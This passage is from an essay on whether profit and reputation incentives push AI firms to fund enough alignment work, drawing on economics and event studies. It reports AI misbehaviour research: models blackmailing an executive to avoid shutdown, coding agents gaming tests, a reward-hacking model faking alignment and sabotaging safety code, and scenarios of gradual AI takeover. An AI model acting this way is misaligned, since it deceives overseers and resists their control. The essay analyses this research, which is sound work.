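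Firms also cannot be charged for damage that nobody has measured. Bengio and colleagues report that evidence about AI risks is slow to emerge and difficult to assess. People already use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, and many cases are documented, but systematic data on how common and serious they are is still limited. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a dilemma for governments, which may lock in useless measures if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait. A firm guided by profit has an easier choice, because waiting saves it money now and other people bear most of the harm if waiting turns out to be a mistake.

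A firm gives less weight to harms that take years to appear, because money later is worth less than money now. Suppose this year's safety spending affects a $5 trillion disaster that would happen in ten years. If the firm's investors expect a return of 10% a year, losing $800 billion in ten years is like losing $308 billion today, and the firm cuts its spending from $2.8 billion to $0.9 billion. According to Leigh, economists commonly discount the future by 3 to 5% a year. At 3%, society would cut its spending only from $6.4 billion to $5.8 billion. Delay therefore widens the gap between the firm's spending and society's, even if the firm would still exist to pay.

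### Research that rivals can use

Testing its own model protects a firm against that model's failures, but alignment research can also protect against failures of other firms' models, because a method that makes one company's AI safer may work for its competitors too. Weil treats this benefit to others as a separate problem from the harm to third parties. Many people can use the same idea at once, and it is hard to use an idea for long without others learning it. Economists call goods like this public goods, and markets usually provide too little of them.

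Suppose a research project costs $2 billion and would cut the yearly chance of a $5 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point at each of five developers, each worth $800 billion. A developer that paid for the project alone would save its owners an expected $0.8 billion, so none would do it. All five together would save an expected $4 billion, so they would gain by sharing the cost, although each would gain more if the other four paid. Society would save an expected $25 billion.

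The cap explains only part of the problem here. If courts could make each developer pay the full $5 trillion for its own disasters, a single developer would save $5 billion from this project and would fund it. But it would still turn down a project that cost $6 billion, although society would save the same $25 billion. Weil therefore thinks liability alone is the wrong tool for the rest of the problem and suggests prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy.

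Companies can keep some ideas secret for a while. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI tightened control over what their staff could publish from about 2022, when they began to commercialize their products. Communications staff could stop a paper that might alarm the public or help a competitor. One former OpenAI employee called the review process an "enormous apparatus". Secrecy gives a developer more reason to pay for research, but it leaves rivals' models less safe.

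Some developers publish useful safety research anyway. In 2025 Anthropic placed AI models in a simulated company where they learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut them down. In most trials, Anthropic's own model and most of the rival models it tested threatened to expose the affair. Anthropic published the results, which gave its competitors free information about their products. It may have done so out of conviction, or because a reputation for safety attracts customers and staff. Either way, the public-good argument implies that firms will do too little of this research rather than none.

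Leigh thinks the same problem distorts the direction of innovation. A company keeps much of the profit from a more capable model, whereas the benefits of better safeguards go partly to its rivals and to future generations. He argues that companies left alone will therefore develop dangerous abilities faster than the means to control them. Countries have a similar problem, because each gains from the others' spending on safety and hopes the others will pay.

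### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation counts only what a firm spends to avoid disaster. But the last section described safety work that pays for itself by making the product better, and firms would do that work even if L were zero. The simplest way to allow for this is to treat p0 as the risk that remains after all the profitable safety work. If that work removes most of the danger, p0 may be so low that society would not want to spend much more either. The capped-loss argument applies only to the remaining risk, so it can't show whether p0 is that low.

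Safety can also mean delay, which the calculation ignores. Customers usually gain more from a useful product than they pay for it, so holding back a good model hurts them as well as the firm. A firm that ignores harm to outsiders also ignores some of the benefits to them, which could be very large for a model that would speed up medical research, for example. A rule that made firms count only the harms could therefore make them too slow. This is a good reason to compare harms with benefits before holding back a model, but a weak reason to skimp on safety work that causes no delay.

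Safety also does not always improve smoothly with money. Suppose the risk stays at 1% until the firm has spent $9 billion, and then disappears. Removing the risk would save the owners of a firm worth $800 billion only $8 billion on average, so they would spend nothing. It would save society $50 billion on average, far more than the cost. When the problem is all or nothing, a firm whose incentive falls slightly short does none of the work instead of most of it.

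The formula also assumes that the firm knows the risk. Leigh notes that house fires are common enough to calculate the risk, about 1 house in 300 each year, and set insurance prices to match. There is no similar record for catastrophes caused by AI. Leigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Between 41% and 51% of them put it above 10%.

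Mistakes about the risk matter more when the incentive is already weak. Suppose that both the firm and society think the risk in Ball's example is 0.2% a year when it is really 1%. The firm would think the risk too small to be worth reducing, so the true risk would stay at 1%. Society would still spend $3.2 billion, which would bring the true risk down to 0.2%.

People inside the firm also have motives other than the share price. Ball told Tegmark that he doubted OpenAI, Anthropic or their main rivals would release a model that seemed likely to threaten the US government. Perhaps he is right, since few executives want to be responsible for a disaster. But these motives can prevent a release only if the danger is obvious beforehand and the people who see it have enough influence to stop the release.

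Those people often own part of the company. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* argues that AI companies should pay the staff who evaluate risk in cash rather than shares. An evaluator who holds $5 million of the company's shares could lose a lot of money by reporting that a profitable model is too dangerous to sell. If the model is released and causes a catastrophe, the shares may become worthless, but the evaluator can't lose more than the shares were worth. Employees with shares therefore have much the same incentives as other owners, because they can gain a lot from a release and their loss from a disaster is capped.

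The calculation also leaves out competition, which can make each firm less careful because a firm that slows down may lose its market to one that does not.

The law could try to make firms bear more of the harm. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, firms underinvest in safety partly because they may be unable to pay the damages a court orders, which lawyers call the judgment-proof problem. The article suggests making AI companies share the damages that any one of them can't afford.

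### Shareholders who own everything else

One answer to the capped-loss argument relies on self-interest alone. A large pension fund or index fund owns shares in most big companies, so if one of them caused a $5 trillion disaster, the fund would also lose money on the rest of its portfolio. Its loss is therefore not capped at V, as the firm's is. James Hawley and Andrew Williams called such investors universal owners in their work on pension funds around 2000. The legal scholar Madison Condon later applied the idea to climate change, arguing that diversified investors have a financial reason to make oil companies pollute less.

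Suppose a fund owns the same fraction of every listed company, and half of the $5 trillion of damage would fall on those companies. The fund would want the AI firm to act as though L were $2.5 trillion. By the formula above, the firm would then spend $5.1 billion a year rather than $2.8 billion, leaving a risk of 0.08% rather than 0.25%. So if universal owners ran AI companies, they would close most of the gap in this example, but they would still ignore harm to people who own no shares.

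Universal owners also gain from AI in ways that a single developer does not, because they own shares in chipmakers, cloud companies and businesses that use AI to cut costs. They may therefore want developers to move faster as well as more safely. Which wish is stronger depends on how likely they think a disaster is. Their loss from extinction is capped like anyone else's, since they can lose no more than their whole portfolio.

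Owning shares in every company doesn't remove the risk from each company's share price either. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the possible end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor" for a company about to go public. Two months later investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, although the company had warned of human extinction in its filing. Many of them probably thought extinction very unlikely. But an investor who took the warning seriously would gain nothing by selling, since money would be useless after an extinction. Shareholders can make themselves safer only by changing what the company does.

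Index fund managers cast most of the votes, but they have little reason to press the AI firm to spend more on safety, because they vote on behalf of clients and earn only a small fee. Suppose a manager holds a tenth of every company for its clients and charges 0.05% of their assets a year. If the AI firm acted as the universal owner would like, the clients would gain about $200 million a year after paying their share of the extra safety spending. The manager would earn about $100,000 in fees on that gain, which might not cover the cost of a campaign to persuade other shareholders.

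Such campaigns sometimes succeed. In 2021 a small hedge fund called Engine No. 1 won three seats on the board of the oil company ExxonMobil over management's opposition, with votes from the largest index-fund managers. But Engine No. 1 also argued that Exxon's strategy was bad for Exxon's own shareholders, so the vote is only weak evidence that diversified investors will make a company give up profits to protect the rest of their portfolio.

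ExxonMobil's shareholders could replace its directors, but this is harder to do at several leading AI companies. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta with a much smaller share of the stock, and Google's founders together hold a majority of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Diversified funds own a lot of both companies but cannot outvote these founders, whose wealth is mostly in a single company. The universal-owner argument applies better to Microsoft, which has no controlling shareholder.

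OpenAI and Anthropic have limited their investors' control. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of its directors. These bodies could decide to spend far more on safety than the formula predicts, because they do not have to maximize profit. But if they did, they would be acting out of a sense of duty rather than commercial self-interest. OpenAI's foundation also owns a large stake in the company, so the money it has for charity depends on how well the business does.

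## The case that firms fix only the failures their customers can see

The capped-loss argument is about how much a firm spends on alignment. Other critics accept that AI companies may spend a great deal, but expect the money to go to the failures that customers notice and pay to avoid. They doubt that this work will also fix systems that serve their owners at other people's expense, or systems that behave well only when someone is checking.

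### Whose goals the AI serves

Customers pay for direct alignment, meaning an AI that does what its operator wants. Korinek and Balwit (2022) use two examples in *Aligned with Whom?* to distinguish this from social alignment. Ted builds a program to screen job applications and leaves race out of the training data because he wants the program to be free of racial bias. Direct alignment fails because the program learns to use names, addresses and schools that correlate with race, so its choices are still biased. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network for as long as possible, and he keeps running it after learning that it is making politics much more polarized. The system does what Mark wants, but social alignment fails because it harms society.

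In a second version of Mark's story, the paper has him dismayed by the polarization. The software and its effects are the same, but this now counts as a failure of direct alignment, because Mark gave the software too narrow a goal. A developer that sells to operators therefore has a commercial reason to fix the system only if Mark minds the polarization.

Direct alignment is hard because the operator has to work out what they want and convey it to the AI, which then has to turn it into the right actions. In another of the paper's examples, Tim asks his phone late at night to "call Jon", and the call wakes up his boss instead of his brother Jonathan. But Tim learns about the mistake at once, and he can buy a different phone. Social alignment has to start from the goals of everyone the system affects, and no customer asks for that. Korinek and Balwit write that social alignment "may be an afterthought"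 for a system's creator. An operator may not even know that the system is harming other people, since finding out costs money and the answer could be inconvenient.

Commercial pressure sometimes protects outsiders, as when employees, consumers and shareholders push companies to drop practices they consider unethical. Korinek and Balwit think such informal pressure is too weak to restrain large organizations and needs the support of laws, taxes and subsidies. They also suggest that society should impose some norms on AI systems directly. Automation could make some old abuses easier to police, since checking one lending algorithm for bias is easier than checking hundreds of loan officers.

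A developer could build such norms into its models without waiting for a law. But a customer that dislikes the limits can switch to a rival, as the Department of War did when Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance. The developer would be better off if all its rivals imposed the same limits, but it cannot make them.

### One AI or many

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, expects industry to put so much effort into aligning one AI with one user that outside researchers would do more good elsewhere. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), he gave research topics scores out of ten, which he stressed were subjective. He scored how neglected work on keeping AI reliable in situations unlike its training was at 5 in 2015 and 3 in 2020, and forecast a 1 by 2030. He gave the same work a 1 for how much it would help humanity survive.

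His reason for the low score counts against trusting the market. He thought that companies release a technology as soon as it is reliable enough to use, so a better method of making AI reliable mostly brings the release date forward. Suppose customers will buy an agent once it gets 99% of tasks right. A new method that could raise this to 99.9% might instead let the company reach 99% six months earlier.

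Paul Christiano, who led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, thought it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against speed and other qualities. If reliability became easier to achieve, they would aim for more of it, and the agent they released would be somewhat more than 99% reliable. Critch replied that reliability dominates decisions about real products so strongly that he could treat it as the only factor.

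Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes how AI systems could together cause human extinction with no single system to blame. In its scenario, companies buy software that automates management, and those that don't buy it fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, too fast for banks and regulators to follow. Goods become cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to prove in court that anyone has been harmed. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. In the end, industry uses up the farmland, water and air that people need. Critch blames competition, because the outcome is the same whether companies automate their managers or their engineers first.

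Christiano objected that an aligned AI running a company would not let its shareholders die. Critch replied with a scenario in which the AI at first checks its decisions with the board. These meetings slow the company down, and its rivals are cutting theirs, so the board tells the AI to stop asking. The AI may warn that it will then understand the board's wishes less well, but the board insists. Each board wants the others to slow down, but they fail to coordinate.

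Christiano thought an AI that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they want is simply misaligned, since that is exactly the fault alignment research is supposed to prevent. He also thought that looking after people would cost too little for competition to eliminate it. He estimated that if one owner reinvests 95% of their income and everyone else reinvests 99%, the owner's share of the world falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If everyone earns equal returns, the fall is closer to a third, which helps his case.

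The researcher Carl Shulman added that governments would intervene. He argued that leaders would learn from their AI advisers, if those advisers were honest, that the companies were about to kill them, and that governments regulate companies and invade small countries over much less. Critch was not reassured, and saw at least a 10% chance this century that competing societies would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out, compared with about 3% for a single AI taking over the world.

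Critch trusted the market more than Christiano did to align one AI with one user. He expected trillion-dollar technology companies to keep trying to make their systems do what the companies want, and said he would send more researchers into that work if they stopped. Christiano pointed out that in Critch's story those companies try and fail. Few people were working on the problem at the time, and he doubted that a company could solve it by hiring people at the last minute. He also expected many users to be reasonably happy with a misaligned system, as long as it appeared to do a good job and passed the best audits that people could understand. Commercial incentives might therefore fail to produce enough alignment for safety, even of the kind that customers pay for.

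### Problems that testing doesn't reveal

Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) argues that if this works for AI, humanity will probably survive, so people who want to prevent extinction should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. His argument is about engineering, but markets improve products in much the same way. Companies make repairs when customers complain, and customers don't complain about faults that nobody notices.

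Wentworth is more interested in ordinary ways of missing a problem than in the dangers many researchers already worry about, such as AI becoming powerful too suddenly for anyone to learn from mistakes, or deceiving its developers. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some of the errors but also learn to write software that fails without a message. The dashboard shows fewer errors, while the customers' experience probably gets worse over time.

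Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they overlook. The model doesn't need to be clever or want to deceive anyone for this to happen, because the training itself favors errors that people miss. Believers in alignment windfalls cite the same technique as safety work that pays for itself. If Wentworth is right, it is profitable partly because it makes the remaining problems harder to see.

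An obvious objection is that companies have always hidden problems, and humanity has survived. Wentworth agrees that large organizations are notorious for hiding problems, but says twentieth-century technology was too weak for the consequences to wipe out humanity.

Sometimes a failure goes unnoticed because nobody asks the right question, even though nobody is hiding anything. Suppose an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that people can build in their garages. It works exactly as promised, and millions of people build one before someone discovers that the design is easy to convert into a bomb. The AI would have said so if anyone had asked, but satisfied customers had no particular reason to ask.

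Damage can also appear too slowly for customers to notice. Leaded gasoline made engines run more smoothly and sold well, but no short laboratory test could have shown what decades of lead in the air would do to people. Drivers could feel the benefit, while the harm was spread over everyone who breathed the exhaust, so customers had little reason to demand a change even if they suspected a problem.

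Customer pressure may reduce the work firms do on hidden faults. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, paying more for those tasks can draw effort away from the others. An AI company whose customers are angry about visible errors may similarly move its best researchers and computing power to those errors and away from the search for hidden ones. This happens when the two kinds of work compete for the same people. If fixing a visible error also removes a hidden one, stronger customer pressure helps with both.

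Wentworth's critics think he draws the line between success and failure too sharply. Fields vary in how quickly and clearly they can test ideas, and researchers can often restate a problem in a form that they can test. A developer can deliberately train a deceptive model in the laboratory and find out which methods expose it, without waiting for a deployed product to deceive its customers. Even if developers have only one chance to get the first truly dangerous system right, they can learn a lot from experiments beforehand.

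*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers whether a developer with a fairly powerful AI that accepts correction in situations resembling its training could improve it in careful steps until it accepts correction everywhere. The essay takes the possibility seriously, but still calls it reckless to build a superintelligence that will supposedly accept correction, and concludes that the attempt would probably fail.

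Laboratory experiments are good evidence that hidden problems can be studied, but they do less to answer the worry that firms will fix only the failures their customers can see. Customers rarely ask for such experiments, and a firm guided by profit has little reason of its own to look for hidden problems.

### Whether customers could tell

Aschenbrenner claimed that alignment would become the main obstacle to selling AI. A reader objected that customers would reward a system that appears to do what they want, which is very different from one that actually does, or that will keep doing so as it becomes more powerful. The reader expected companies to spend heavily on preventing embarrassments like Bing's threats to a journalist, but much of that work would rely on human feedback, which might not work on stronger models. Companies might then fool themselves into thinking that their systems were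 safe.

The same reader concluded that companies will fund the research that helps them sell products, so philanthropists and independent researchers should work on problems whose solutions have no customers yet.

Another reader replied that Aschenbrenner was relying on society rather than on customers. Relying on society requires thoughtful experts to notice the danger, officials to listen to them rather than to other experts, and governments to have enough power over the labs to act. The reader doubted that officials could easily get this right for the release of AI systems, and thought controlling their development would be much harder and eventually necessary.

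A separate online debate considered whether a company could win customers by proving that its AI is aligned. A skeptic compared this with ESG labels, which tell shoppers and investors that a company does well on environmental, social and governance standards. From a quick look at the research, the skeptic thought these labels have a small but noticeable effect on what people buy. The proof would also be very complicated, and the skeptic guessed that fewer than 500 people, and perhaps nobody, could check it.

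A more optimistic participant thought the comparison with ESG was wrong. A shopper gains nothing personally from a company's good ESG record, but a customer does gain from an AI that is really on their side. The participant thought customers had shown little interest in alignment because they had no selfish reason to care yet. Customers also would not have to check the proof themselves, since a few specialists commonly verify a safety argument and everyone else trusts them. A regulator or a government AI safety institute could play that role. This is a good answer, although it makes the market depend on an institution that the market may not provide.

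The skeptic returned to the subject after OpenAI released o3 in 2025. By then several companies had sold models that blatantly lied to their users. People complained but kept using them, and the skeptic had also switched to them because they were more capable. This suggested that customers would often prefer a capable, slightly misaligned model to a weaker, better-behaved one. Companies did respond to some complaints, as when OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users too much, but overall the skeptic had become less hopeful about consumer pressure, and the optimist agreed.

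They had been discussing faults that people could see, but the skeptic argued that a seriously misaligned AI would probably behave well in everyday use, because behaving badly would give it away. Buyers then couldn't tell it from an aligned AI by using it, just as they can't feel the difference between two shirts with different ESG ratings. A third participant thought that customers might still worry about an AI that would, on rare occasions, steal from them. If laboratory tests had caught some models carrying out elaborate schemes, people might pay for a model that was less likely to do so. This could work only if somebody runs the tests and publishes the results, and a developer that does so may frighten its own customers.

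A single customer would learn very little from its own experience. Suppose an agent sabotages one task in every million, and a company gives it 1,000 tasks a month. The company has about a 1.2% chance of suffering any sabotage in a year. After a year of 12,000 tasks without an incident, it can be fairly confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 4,000, which is 250 times the true rate.

A developer with a million such customers would be much better able to notice the sabotage, since its agents would sabotage about 12,000 tasks a year. But it would learn from these cases only if customers recognized and reported them, and most would look like ordinary mistakes. If the AI were waiting for an opportunity that had not yet come, there would be no incidents to report.

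### Reward hacking as a test

In August 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer known for his work at the AI policy group Encode, asked whether business pressure against everyday failures will solve the hard alignment problems. Reward hacking is a good test because customers dislike it and researchers suspect that it can lead to more serious misalignment. Developers have a commercial reason to stop the cheating, but it is unclear whether they will also remove its underlying cause.

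Customers often can't see how much reward hacking there is. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming jobs, from a small program that reads data files to an entire operating system. The agents received a written specification and tests that checked each feature separately, while the researchers kept back other tests that combined the features. For a database, the visible tests might check selecting, joining and grouping records separately, while a hidden test would ask for all three at once. The specification required the features to work together, so a proper solution would pass both sets. The researchers measured reward hacking as the percentage of visible tests passed minus the percentage of hidden tests passed.

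The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden ones varied widely. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, had average gaps of about 43 to 48 percentage points between its visible and hidden scores. On jobs whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, the worst gap was 21 points. On jobs of more than 25,000 lines it reached 100, meaning the software passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. The gap in the worst tenth of cases grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the job, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs.

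Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. An agent that honestly tried to make the features work together and failed would get the same score as one that cheated. Either way, though, the customer gets a test report that looks perfect and software that doesn't work.

Stronger models had smaller gaps, which supports the optimists, since competition to build more capable models would then reduce the problem. But even the best models had a gap, and giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close it. Customers can also protect themselves by holding back some tests. If enough of them did, developers would lose sales by shipping agents that pass only the tests they can see. Business pressure can plausibly reduce this fault, although customers first have to learn to look for it.

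It is harder to say what happens to the rest of the model's behavior. In late 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment on this, starting with a model that had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained to be a helpful assistant. They taught it about ways to cheat on programming tests, in some versions by training it on documents that described them. Then they trained it by trial and error on real programming tasks that Anthropic had used in its own work, choosing ones they knew allowed cheating.

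The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained or rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with people who had malicious aims, and pretended to be aligned. When asked to work on the code for a safety research project, including a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. The researchers had made cheating unusually likely by choosing tasks that were easy to cheat on and describing the tricks, so the experiment is poor evidence of how often this happens in commercial models. It is much better evidence that learning to cheat on tests can change how a model behaves elsewhere.

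One remedy the researchers tried was ordinary safety training with human feedback, using the kinds of questions people ask a chatbot. This made the model behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. A company that tested the model only in chat would have concluded that the problem was gone, and so would its chat customers.

Other remedies were more thorough. Preventing the cheating also prevented the broader misalignment. Safety training worked better when it covered a wider range of situations, including work as an agent. The strangest remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable. The model still cheated nearly all the time, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75–90%. The likely explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions also learns to break rules in general, while a model that cheats with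 permission learns only a trick for passing tests.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports a similar conclusion. It tested whether models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks were more deceptive in other settings. In one set of scenarios, a model had a chance to remove safety checks while trying to make software more efficient. The paper concluded that reward hacking caused some misaligned behaviors beyond the cheating.

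Business pressure could therefore solve part of a hard problem by accident. If customers complain that agents fake test results, and the developer fixes its training tasks so that they no longer reward cheating, the fix may also prevent sabotage that customers would never have discovered. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, the visible and hidden work would be complements.

But the developer can also satisfy its customers without fixing the hidden problem. Suppose it trains the model against the particular tricks that customers have reported, until the complaints stop. If the model learns subtler tricks instead, customers see less cheating, but the model is still rewarded for it, and the broader misalignment may remain. Permitting the cheating removed most of the hidden misalignment but did nothing about the cheating that customers mind, so customer complaints alone would never lead a developer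 to that remedy. Anthropic's researchers found it because they were looking for misalignment outside the tasks on which the model had cheated.

The misbehavior in that experiment was also fairly easy to find, because the model often wrote out its harmful reasoning where researchers could read it. If a more capable model left such reasoning out and cheated only where no test could catch it, customers would have nothing to complain about, and the developer would need some other reason to keep looking for problems.

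## Which harms reputation and customer exit punish

When a firm's misconduct comes to light, economists can estimate from its share price how much it will lose as customers, lenders and suppliers turn against it. Researchers have done this for false accounts, pollution, plane crashes and cyberattacks. Their results suggest that markets can punish a firm severely for harming the people it trades with, but hardly at all for harming anyone else.

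### Separating reputation from fines

The usual method is called an event study. Researchers estimate how a share would have moved on an ordinary day and compare this with how it moved when the news broke. Suppose a share normally moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the whole market. On the day a newspaper reports that the company misled its customers, the market falls 1% and the share falls 4%. The market explains 1.2 points of the fall. The other 2.8 points are the abnormal return, or in symbols

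AR = R − (α + β·M)

where R is the share's return that day, M is the market's return, and α and β describe how the share moved with the market before the news, usually over about a year of trading.

If the company was worth $10 billion, the news cost its owners $280 million. Suppose a regulator fined it $30 million and ordered it to pay its customers $50 million. Economists call the remaining $200 million the reputational loss, their estimate of the future profit the company will lose because others will trade with it on worse terms.

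The method works best when the news surprises investors and includes the size of the fine. That rarely happens in American cases. A company may admit a problem, then announce an investigation, then face charges and shareholder lawsuits, so researchers have to add up the share price falls on many separate days over several years. If the misconduct was profitable, the loss that remains after subtracting the fines may also include the profit the company gives up by stopping.

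### False accounts and pollution

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, followed all 585 cases of false accounting that the US authorities opened between 1978 and 2002. For the 384 firms with enough data, the falls in share price on the days when news came out added up to 38% of the firm's value on average. The researchers estimated that 24.5% of this loss corrected a price the false accounts had inflated, and that another 8.8% reflected expected fines and lawsuits. They attributed the remaining two thirds to lost reputation, which was over 7.5 times the legal penalties. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its value, its shareholders lost that dollar and about three more.

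The victims here were investors, who had bought shares on false information and could refuse to trust the company again. The figures cover only firms that the authorities caught. The researchers compared these cases with the number of companies that corrected their published accounts, and guessed very roughly that the authorities caught between 40% and 80% of offenders. Outsiders may be much less likely to discover a hidden fault in an AI model, and a large penalty deters less if firms rarely face it.

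Pollution harms people who mostly have no dealings with the polluter. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so there was no sign of a further loss from reputation. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the paper covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Share values fell by 1.69% on average when the press first reported an allegation, and by 1.58% when the authorities announced formal charges.

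In the 148 cases with known penalties, legal costs averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, but the shares fell by only 0.62%, which left nothing to attribute to reputation. When cases that first came to light at a settlement were excluded, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the fall, too little to distinguish from zero. Companies that eventually paid larger fines lost more value, but the type of harm made no clear difference.

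Even if the public has become less tolerant of polluters since 2000, this has not visibly made up for weaker fines. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reran the original analysis and repeated it with newer cases. The original result held up. In the newer cases, shares fell by less than before, and there was still no significant reputational penalty on average. Legal penalties had risen in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' value. Wehrly worked on both papers, so this is not a fully independent check.

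### Customers and outsiders under the same regulator

Fraud and pollution differ in many ways besides who the victims are. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) makes a closer comparison, using British companies that broke financial rules between 2001 and January 2011. At the time, regulators normally announced nothing until they had finished a case and set the fine, and shareholders hardly ever sued afterwards, so investors learned about the misconduct and its legal cost on the same day.

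The researchers started with 341 announcements, of which 83 concerned listed companies. They dropped cases in which the news had leaked, the compensation was unknown, the company had changed hands or other important news came out at the same time, which left 40. In 26 of these, the company had harmed its customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable products. In the other 14, it had harmed third parties, for example by failing to guard against money laundering or by trading shares to move the market price.

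| | Customers or investors harmed | Third parties harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share value over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine, as a share of the firm's value | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation, as a share of the firm's value | 0.18% | none |
| Change left after adding back the payments | −2.31% | +0.43% |

Neither gain in the right-hand column is statistically distinguishable from zero. Companies that harmed third parties paid somewhat larger fines, yet investors did not lower their valuations. Across all 40 cases, Armour and colleagues put the reputational loss at nearly nine times the fines. If compensation is added to the fines, their averages still imply a ratio of about five.

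They also checked whether share prices fell only because the companies lost the profit from a forbidden activity. If so, shares should have fallen further when the misconduct was clearly profitable, such as misleading advertising, than when it was not, such as careless handling of customers' data. They found no significant difference. Larger companies lost a smaller percentage of their value, perhaps because investors already knew more about them, but this result disappeared in some versions of the analysis.

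Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained in 1981 that a company with a good name earns extra profit on every future sale, which it will lose if customers discover that it cheated them. Suppose the extra profit is $50 million a year. At an interest rate of 10%, this is worth $500 million today, so the company would lose money by cheating customers to save $100 million if they were sure to find out. If the chance that they find out is only one in ten, the expected loss is $50 million, less than the $100 million saved, and cheating is profitable. If the victims are outsiders, customers may have no reason to leave even when they know everything, in which case the $500 million is not at risk.

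Customers could still treat harm to outsiders as a warning about how the company will treat them, reasoning that a bank that ignores money laundering may be careless with deposits too. The British results suggest that investors did not expect many customers to reason this way, but they cover only 14 cases, and breaches such as late reports of transactions are unlikely to anger anyone outside the industry. A disaster that killed many bystanders could provoke a much stronger reaction. BP's shares lost about half their value in the ten weeks after the 2010 explosion at its well in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed eleven workers and polluted the coast. But BP's bill for cleanup, fines and claims eventually passed $60 billion, so legal liability accounts for much of that fall.

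### When the victims are customers

Airline crashes are a better test of how well customers can enforce safety, because most of the dead are passengers. *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989) compared 34 crashes that pilots caused with 22 in which the airline was not at fault. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reports that shares fell about 2.3% over two days after the crashes pilots caused, a loss of up to $31 million in 1990 dollars. Higher insurance premiums explained a third to a half of that loss. Shares fell about half as much after the other crashes, and Mitchell and Maloney concluded that the market did not punish airlines that were not to blame. Rose is less sure, because the difference between the two groups is not statistically clear.

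Even the larger figure, roughly $80 million in today's money, is small compared with the harm from a crash that kills 100 people, which is about $1 billion at the usual value of a life. Insurers pay most of the families' claims, and this affects the airline through its premiums.

Passengers also forget quickly. In July 1989, a United Airlines DC-10 crashed in Sioux City, Iowa. In the next two weeks, about one in three travelers who would normally have booked a DC-10 chose another plane. Within eight weeks, bookings were back to within 10% of their earlier level. A study of 13 crashes between 1978 and 1985 found that the airline involved lost traffic equal to 10–15% of a normal month, spread over four months, but the estimate was imprecise.

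A plane's maker is in a position like an AI developer's, since the airline deals with the passengers. McDonnell Douglas, which built the DC-10, lost about 10% of its market value in the four days after a 1979 crash in Chicago killed 273 people, and about another 10% when the Federal Aviation Administration grounded every DC-10. After the Sioux City crash, the company's shares moved with the market, even though early reports blamed the plane's design. Rose thinks investors in 1979 may have been reacting mainly to the regulator, which could force the company to make expensive changes.

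She also warns against reading too much into a small fall in share price. Passengers know that flying carries some risk, so one crash may not tell them that an airline is worse than they thought. If airlines were already very careful because they feared for their reputations, we would see few crashes caused by negligence and mild reactions to the rest. Reactions would also be mild if passengers paid no attention to safety records, so we can't tell from share prices which is true.

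Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, found large movements in airline shares after accidents, but attributed them to investors making short-term bets and concluded that share losses do not directly motivate airlines to be safer. The evidence that rules helped is clearer. In the late 1970s the Federal Aviation Administration imposed stricter training and equipment requirements on small commuter airlines, and their rate of passenger deaths then fell by more than half.

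### Why share-price studies of AI need caution

Cyberattacks resemble AI failures more closely than plane crashes do, but economists disagree about whether cyberattacks affect share prices at all. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) used news of attacks on 119 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. Shares fell by an average of 0.89% over three days, in line with most earlier studies, which also found an effect. The fall was highly significant on an ordinary statistical test.

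That test assumes each company's share price moves independently and is no more volatile than usual. Neither assumption is safe, because the victims are often similar companies, an attack on one may move the shares of the others, and share prices swing more widely when there is news. When Celeny and colleagues corrected for these problems, the average effect was no longer significant.

Some attacks still seemed to reduce companies' value. Data theft cut it by 1.3% on average, and health care companies lost 5.21% after attacks of all kinds. Ransomware attacks had no detectable effect. These differences fit the British pattern, since stolen data often belongs to customers or patients. But the researchers divided the sample in many ways, and some of the divisions would have looked important by chance.

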